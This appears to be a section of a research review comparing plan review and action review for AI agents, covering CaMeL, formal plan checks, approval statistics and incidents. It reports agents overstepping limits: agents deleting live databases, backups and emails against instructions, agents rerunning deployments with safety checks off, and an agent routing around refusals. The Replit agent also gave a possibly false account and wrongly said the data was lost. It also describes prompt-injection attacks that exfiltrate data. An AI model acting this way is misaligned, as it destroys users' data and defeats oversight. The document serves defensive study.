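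### How to make a plan binding

A developer can take four measures to make the agent keep to an approved plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in the team's messages and tell him that a meeting starts at three.

If an agent's plan is fixed before the agent reads outside content, that content can't add steps to the plan. Suppose the plan is to read the messages, extract the address and send the email. A message with an instruction to forward the whole conversation to an outsider would arrive too late to add that step. But according to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, the component that carries out a step can itself be an ordinary agent loop. A hostile message could then redirect the agent within that step.

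The same guide recommends giving the agent only the tool it needs for the current step, so that it can't send email while it is reading messages. A tool's arguments, such as an email's recipient, are harder to restrict because the plan's author may not know the address yet. The plan can instead specify where the address must come from, such as the company directory. Neither restriction protects the content that passes between steps. If an agent summarises a report from a hostile website and emails the summary to the chief executive, the email may contain a malicious link even though the agent followed the plan.

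**A changed plan should go back to the reviewer.** A plan that the agent revises after reading outside content may include an attacker's instruction, so the old approval shouldn't carry over. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to limit how often an agent has to ask for approval. Their system labels data as trusted or untrusted and asks a person about an action only when it can't show that the action complies with a security policy. On AgentDojo, a basic version needed up to a third fewer approvals than an agent that asked about every consequential action, without completing fewer tasks.

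A more advanced version, Prudentia, can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This cut requests by up to almost half compared with an earlier system. But endorsing the email gives every line in it the user's authority, so a user who skims it may approve a planted instruction. The researchers counted requests on harmless tasks and assumed that users would approve every one, so they didn't measure how well people make these decisions.

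If an agent skips the restore test, a reviewer has no action to block. A program that compares the record of the agent's actions with the plan can detect the omission and block the next step, the deletion, until the record contains a successful test. This works best when each step of the plan specifies a tool and a required result. Judges agreed poorly with one another in Oota and colleagues' study, which suggests that loosely worded steps would make such a check unreliable.

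### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the fixed plan with controls on each tool call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees outside content.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables.
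3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as Bob's address, the interpreter asks a quarantined model to extract it. That model has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code inspects the arguments and their origins, and allows or denies the call.

A hostile message can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. A policy that accepts recipients only from trusted sources would block the email, but it would also block emails to Bob's genuine address, because that address comes from the same untrusted messages.

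#### Security

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in teams where a lead agent delegates work to specialists. They turned the policies off, so the results mainly show the effect of separating the plan from the data. Each percentage is the share of 949 attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended to the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
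| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

When each agent ran CaMeL, the few attacks that succeeded used the handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asked the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The lead agent included the summary in its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned an extra email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider. The lead agent's plan never changed, so a person who had approved only that plan would have had no warning. The extended version closes this route by sending instructions and data separately.

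These attacks rarely or never succeeded against the two newest models even without CaMeL, so CaMeL had little to prevent. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attacks adapted to a model succeed more often than the fixed attacks in the benchmark.

#### Cost

CaMeL's protection makes agents less capable. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Extending it to the whole team lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from defences of this kind at up to 30% on AgentDojo. This is partly because the planning model has to write code to handle results it has never seen. It also can't plan a job whose steps are in a document it isn't allowed to read, such as the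 email with ten tasks.

An agent operating a desktop computer faces this problem at every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had models write a complete plan in advance, with a branch for each situation the models could foresee. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the restriction, the system completed 28% on its first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

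These plans averaged 213 lines of code, with 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo's simpler tasks. About half of each plan was fallback code that a given run never used. A plan this complete leaves the agent little freedom, but few people would review it carefully, so a program may have to review it instead.

Attackers can also exploit the branches of an approved plan. Many plans include a step for closing a cookie notice, so Foerster and colleagues placed a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent mistook it for a real one, clicked it and landed on the attacker's site, without departing from its plan.

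### Formal checks before and during the run

Because CaMeL's plans are programs, a formal checker can examine them before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the program into a finite set of states with the possible moves between them. A model checker, a program that explores every path through those states, then tests the plan against rules written in temporal logic. In the backup example, a rule might be:

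A[¬drop_column U restore_tested]

A means "on every path" and U means "until", so the agent must not drop the column until it has called the restore test. If a path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the planning model uses it to repair the plan.

Passing the check guarantees that no path in the modelled plan breaks the rule, but the backup may still fail to restore when the agent tests it. The plan needs a branch that stops if the test fails, and something has to read the result during the run.

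The researchers tried seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer and eventually closing every ticket it opens. They wrote one unsafe plan to break each rule. The check before execution caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL's run-time check caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result shows what the method can do, not how often it would help. The ticket rule shows the advantage of checking the whole plan, because a checker that looks only at proposed actions has nothing to block when an agent never closes a ticket.

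Some rules depend on facts that nobody has before the run. Of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo's tools, Nikolaou and colleagues could fully check 22 in advance. The other six depended on facts such as who can open a shared file when the agent sends it. Strict policies also block legitimate work. On 97 tasks with no attack, the advance check and CaMeL blocked the same 17 plans.

An advance check needs a complete plan because its guarantee covers only the paths the plan contains. If one step is "study the results and decide what to do next", almost any action could follow, and the checker would have to reject the plan or leave everything after that step unchecked. Loops cause a milder problem. The checker has to allow for any number of repetitions, so it can reject a plan that would have been safe in practice. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python is too hard to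 analyse and proposes a simpler language with bounded loops and plain conditions. Nikolaou and colleagues found the restricted form workable, but had to ask the model to rewrite plans that used unsupported operations.

A run-time check uses the real arguments and the current state, and doesn't need the complete plan. If every tool call has to pass through it, it can guarantee that no call breaking its rule will run. It can't guarantee a safe outcome, because blocking step four doesn't undo the first three. Dantas and colleagues report that run-time monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65% in one study of household agents, but that such monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

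Both kinds of check depend on the rule being right. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25–34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. Nikolaou and colleagues reduce the risk by having the model fill in fixed templates, which trusted code turns into formulas. This prevents malformed rules, but a well-formed rule can still misstate what the user wanted, in which case a checker would prove that the plan satisfies the wrong requirement.

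### Enforcing a plan is a form of action review

To hold an agent to its plan, the harness has to check each tool call against the approved plan just before the call runs. This is action review with the plan supplying some of the rules, so plan review alone can't make a plan binding. If nothing enforces the approved plan, whether the agent follows it depends on the habits that Oota and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured.

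The approved plan can also help an action checker tell what the user has agreed to. In the first version of the earlier model, action review missed 12 harmful runs whose danger the plan didn't show. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 of those runs required a tool the plan never mentioned. Limiting the agent to the approved tools would stop those 4. The benefit would be smaller if a guard model already blocked unexpected tool calls. Plan review and action review are therefore partly complements and partly substitutes.

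Enforcement gives no protection when the approved plan is dangerous. If the engineer had approved the original plan to delete the old backups and then run the migration, a binding system would have carried out both steps. An action checker that would otherwise have stopped the deletion might even have allowed it because the user had approved the plan. Irreversible steps therefore need their own check at run time, even when the plan names them.

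## Approval records, interviews and incidents from agents in use

The largest published record of how people respond to plans and permission prompts in their own work comes from Claude Code. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users reject 39% of the plans they see and 3% of the permission prompts. These figures don't show that people catch thirteen times as much danger when they review plans.

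### Rejected plans and rejected commands

A user can reject a safe plan. In Felder and colleagues' study, nearly half of the requests developers made in ordinary plan modes asked for clarification, more detail or a different presentation.

Users also have more to disagree with in a plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Someone who already has an approach in mind will often find that the agent's plan differs from it. That would explain why people push back on plans, but it doesn't suggest that they are finding dangers.

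A 3% rejection rate for commands isn't necessarily low, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and no others would have a rejection rate of 0.1%. The experiment with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence of inattention, because they approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Agents also show people far more permission prompts than plans. The run in the earlier example had one plan and 40 prompts. At a 3% rejection rate, the user would reject an average of 1.2 commands per run. If rejections were independent, about 70% of runs would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower because rejections tend to cluster in the same runs, but users may still reject a command in more runs than they reject a plan.

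There is no figure for how often people reject dangerous plans. If danger made no difference to their decisions, they would reject dangerous and safe plans at the same 39% rate. A study by He and colleagues found something close to this pattern, since participants distrusted flawed and correct plans about equally often. A dangerous plan that a user rejects for its layout may also return with the dangerous step still in it. Anthropic could investigate by sampling rejected plans, recording why users rejected them and checking whether the next version dropped a dangerous step, but it has not published such a sample.

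### Plan approval at Atlassian

The software company Atlassian recorded a much higher approval rate for plans. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a coding system that Atlassian built into its task tracker, Jira, for its own engineers. HULA used GPT-4 to choose which files to change and write a plan for changing them. The engineer could edit the plan or ask for another, and HULA wrote no code until the engineer approved one.

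The researchers followed 663 tasks over two months in 2024.

| Stage reached | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved a plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Engineer merged the code | 56 | 59% |

The 82% approval rate can be consistent with the 39% rejection rate in Claude Code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted tasks in which the engineer approved a plan, possibly after editing it or asking for a new one. Anthropic's figure is a share of the plans shown. If users rejected 39% of plans and each task got up to two attempts, about 85% of tasks would still end with an approved plan. The other 18% of HULA's tasks include some in which the engineer stopped using the tool at that point without rejecting a plan.

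Engineers often seem to have approved plans without much confidence in them. Only 13% of the approved plans led to merged code. In a survey of 109 users, 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the task, and 36% agreed that the changes matched how they would have done it themselves. But some code may have gone unmerged because HULA wrote poor code from a good plan, or because engineers copied the code into a branch of their own.

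Approving a doubtful plan was also fairly safe at Atlassian, because HULA only proposed code, which engineers could review before merging. Doing so would be riskier with an agent that can change live systems. Atlassian's later guide, *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, recommends approvals for actions that people can't cleanly undo.

### How users switch action review off

Many Claude Code users have reduced the number of prompts they see by writing allow-rules, which let matching commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly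 the same effect because a Python program can run shell commands.

Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. When auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores the broadest allow-rules, so the commands they cover still go to the guard model.

For someone who bypasses the prompts and has no automated check, approving a plan may be the only review in the run. In the earlier model, this sets q, the chance that action review stops a harm visible in the plan, to zero. If the other values stay the same, plan review would stop 24 of 100 harmful runs, compared with 12 when action review works as first assumed. But nobody would stop the 60 harmful runs whose plans don't show the danger. People who turn off prompts to save time may also read plans quickly,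 in which case 24 is too high.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The model also judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

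Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show that auto mode cuts serious harm by 60%. Suppose 24 of every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm in each mode, and the safety system flags all 24. If it flags 381 of the 10,000 sessions with manual approval and 1,000 in auto mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally safe.

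This could happen if the system tended to flag sessions in which the automated check had blocked something. Such sessions are fairly common, since the check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer. Anthropic doesn't explain what triggers a flag, so the bias could instead make the benefit look smaller than it is.

Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to personally review high-stakes production changes would have put riskier work into the manual group. But people who chose auto mode may have given their agents longer and more ambitious tasks.

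Agents under "manual approval" can still run a command without asking the user if an allow-rule covers it. Such rules are widespread, so some of the harmful actions in that group may have run without a prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how many of them a user had approved.

The comparison agrees with the tester experiment, in which people and the automated check judged the same commands. Together they give a good reason to prefer the check to people's ordinary approval clicks. Neither measures the effect of plan review, because Anthropic didn't separate users who had approved a plan from those who hadn't.

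### More automatic approval and more interruptions

People change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

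Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. It acknowledges other explanations: experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and beginners could object at a prompt without having to interrupt, because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time.

The reasons users interrupted offer little evidence that they were catching dangerous actions. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic doesn't count those separately. Interrupting also works better against a long series of edits than against a deletion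 that takes a few seconds.

The agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before an action. These questions let the user make some of the decisions that a plan review would cover, and at a better time, because the agent has already found out what the options are. They protect the user only if the agent recognises that a choice is important enough to ask about.

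The same study examined nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public API and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If that rate applied to runs with 40 actions, someone who reviewed only irreversible actions would receive about one request every three runs, which is few enough to review carefully. However, a model judged the calls one at a time, and Anthropic could not reconstruct how they fitted into longer sequences. The 0.8% therefore doesn't include combinations of calls that are irreversible even though each call can be undone.

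### What developers say they do

Interviews can show how people use plans, which usage records mostly can't. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before a task, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

Developers who planned with the agent often did much more than approve the plan. They asked the agent to justify its choices, requested revisions and sometimes wrote some of the code themselves when they couldn't get the plan right in words. They also divided large jobs into small tasks that they could test separately.

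Small tasks have short plans, which are easier to check, but dividing the work can hide a dangerous combination of steps. If an engineer asks for the backup deletion on Monday and the migration on Tuesday, each plan contains one ordinary step. A plan reviewer would then need a history of earlier tasks, just as an action reviewer needs a history of earlier actions.

Because the developers rarely watched a run, they noticed problems through indirect signs, such as a task that took unusually long. One had turned to detailed written specifications because checking every step was "not scalable", and hoped the agent would follow the resulting task list "blindly". This developer had partly replaced watching the agent with planning, which is risky if the agent departs from its plan as often as the agents in Oota and colleagues' tests did.

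Approving a plan didn't always lead developers to check less. Some still examined the finished code closely, including one who read and approved every line of serious software. Others relied on test results, which can reveal a broken feature but may not show that the agent deleted something while working.

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews about permissions with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, all conducted a year later. The table shows answers from the 107 people who were asked about permissions. Some questions allowed more than one answer.

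| What respondents said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve them by default | 20.6% |
| Take less care over time | 33.6% |
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges | 76.6% |
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent as it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |

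More than two-thirds of survey respondents said they intervene while the agent works, although Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely watched. Both results can be true, because the survey didn't measure how often people did each thing, and someone can intervene occasionally without watching most runs. People may also overestimate how careful they are. Nearly half of respondents said they read requests carefully, while Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

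One interviewee's experience debugging with Codex shows a limit of reviewing single actions. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. The researchers recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, "don't read my password file" still allows the agent to look for the password elsewhere, so a user who wants to rule that out needs a way to say "don't do anything that needs my password."

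Plan review lets a person reject an approach before the agent tries any version of it. It would have been less useful here if the agent thought of the other route only after the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change one project, and the agent changed others too. If an approved plan had named that one project, an action checker could have used the plan to block changes to the others, even though the agent's permissions allowed them.

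### Actions that Anthropic's check caught

Anthropic describes three dangerous actions that its automated check blocked in sessions run by its own staff. An earlier Anthropic post gives other examples of what the check should block, adapted from an internal log of agents' mistakes. The table lists the three blocked actions, then three examples from the earlier post. The last column assumes that a reviewer of the action also sees the user's request.

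| What the agent tried to do | Would the first plan have shown it? | What an action reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed | No, the plan would name the internal drive | The public destination |
| Kill processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software) and delete others, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs | Only if it gave the step and its scale | The number of targets |
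| Assign a role with full control of a cloud account when the user wanted read-only access to billing | Only if it named the role | The mismatch between the role and the request |
| Delete branches from a shared code repository after a request to "clean up old branches" | Probably, if it said which copies of the branches | The exact branches |
| Search files for other credentials after a login error | No, the error came later | A search for credentials that the user never mentioned |
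| Repeat a deployment with its safety check turned off after the check failed | No, the failure came later | The setting that skips the check |

In three of the six cases, a step failed and the agent improvised. A plan written beforehand would not normally include the improvised step. The reviewer could add an instruction such as "if the upload fails, stop and ask me", but would have to foresee the failure, and the harness would have to enforce the instruction.

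The branch deletion is the strongest example in favor of plan review. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and a plan that mentioned the shared repository would have exposed the misunderstanding. But the request to approve the deletion, which listed the exact branches, would have exposed it too, so plan review would have added safety only if the action reviewer missed the problem.

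The cloud role example shows how much can depend on a single argument. The intention, "Give this person read-only billing access", was safe, but the agent made a mistake in how it tried to carry it out. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people leave most decisions about how to carry out a task to the agent.

### Replit, July 2025

A coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), had told the agent not to change code without permission.

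When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent said it had run unauthorised commands after some queries returned nothing. This explanation may be unreliable, because a model can give a plausible but false account of its behaviour. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he then restored it.

If the explanation is right, the danger arose during the run, and a plan written beforehand would not have included the deletion. An approval prompt would very probably have stopped the command, because Lemkin had ruled out all changes. His instruction was in effect a request for action review, but the software did not hold the command for his approval.

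Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate databases for development and live use, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. The planning mode would protect the database even if nobody read the plan, because the agent couldn't change anything in that mode. Once the user let the agent start work, the database's safety would depend on the other measures.

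### OpenClaw, February 2026

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used an agent called OpenClaw to manage her email. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". She was asking to review its plan before it acted. This worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but when Yue connected her main inbox, the agent deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working.

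According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue's main inbox was much larger than the test one, and she said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software compresses the earlier part.

The agent started deleting without waiting for Yue's decision, so reading the plan more carefully wouldn't have helped her. Either kind of review would probably have worked if the software had enforced it. For example, OpenClaw could have kept its delete tool locked until Yue approved a list of messages. Plan review suits this task because one list of 200 emails is easier to check than 200 separate prompts. The incident also shows that a review step that works in a trial on a small task may fail on a long one.

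### PocketOS, April 2026

The third incident resembles the backup example. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, describes a data loss at a company that makes software for rental businesses. A coding agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and all its backups, causing a 30-hour outage for customers.

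The agent had been doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, according to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put more of the blame on the systems around the model. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the agent's access token also worked outside staging.

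A plan for the routine task would have had no reason to include deleting a volume, so this danger also arose during the run. An action reviewer would have had a chance to stop the deletion, but the command might have looked like the removal of test storage, and the reviewer needed to know what else was on the volume to see the danger. A rule that blocked every volume deletion until a person had checked the contents would not have depended on anyone recognising the danger.

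The PocketOS deletion took only one call, unlike the harm in the backup example, so a plan reviewer had no combination of actions to notice. Whatever the reviewers did, a narrower token could have prevented the deletion, and keeping the backups elsewhere would have allowed recovery.

### Which harms reach the record

In all three damaging incidents, the danger seems to have arisen after the work began. This doesn't show that most dangers arise that way, because public reports cover harm that nobody stopped. If an engineer notices that a plan would delete the only backups and rejects it, there is no accident to report. Anthropic's examples are biased in a different way, because it chose them to illustrate what an action checker can catch.

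The press accounts also rely heavily on what the affected users posted online, and nobody has published the full trajectories. Even perfect records of a few incidents, drawn from an unknown number of runs, could not show how often either kind of review fails.

Companies that operate agents could produce better evidence from the plans their users reject. They could run a sample of those plans in a sandbox, with an action checker on, and count how many still ended in harm. Each harmful run would be a case that plan review had stopped and action review would have missed. The companies would also need to sample approved plans, since the rejected plans would not include dangerous ones that users accepted.
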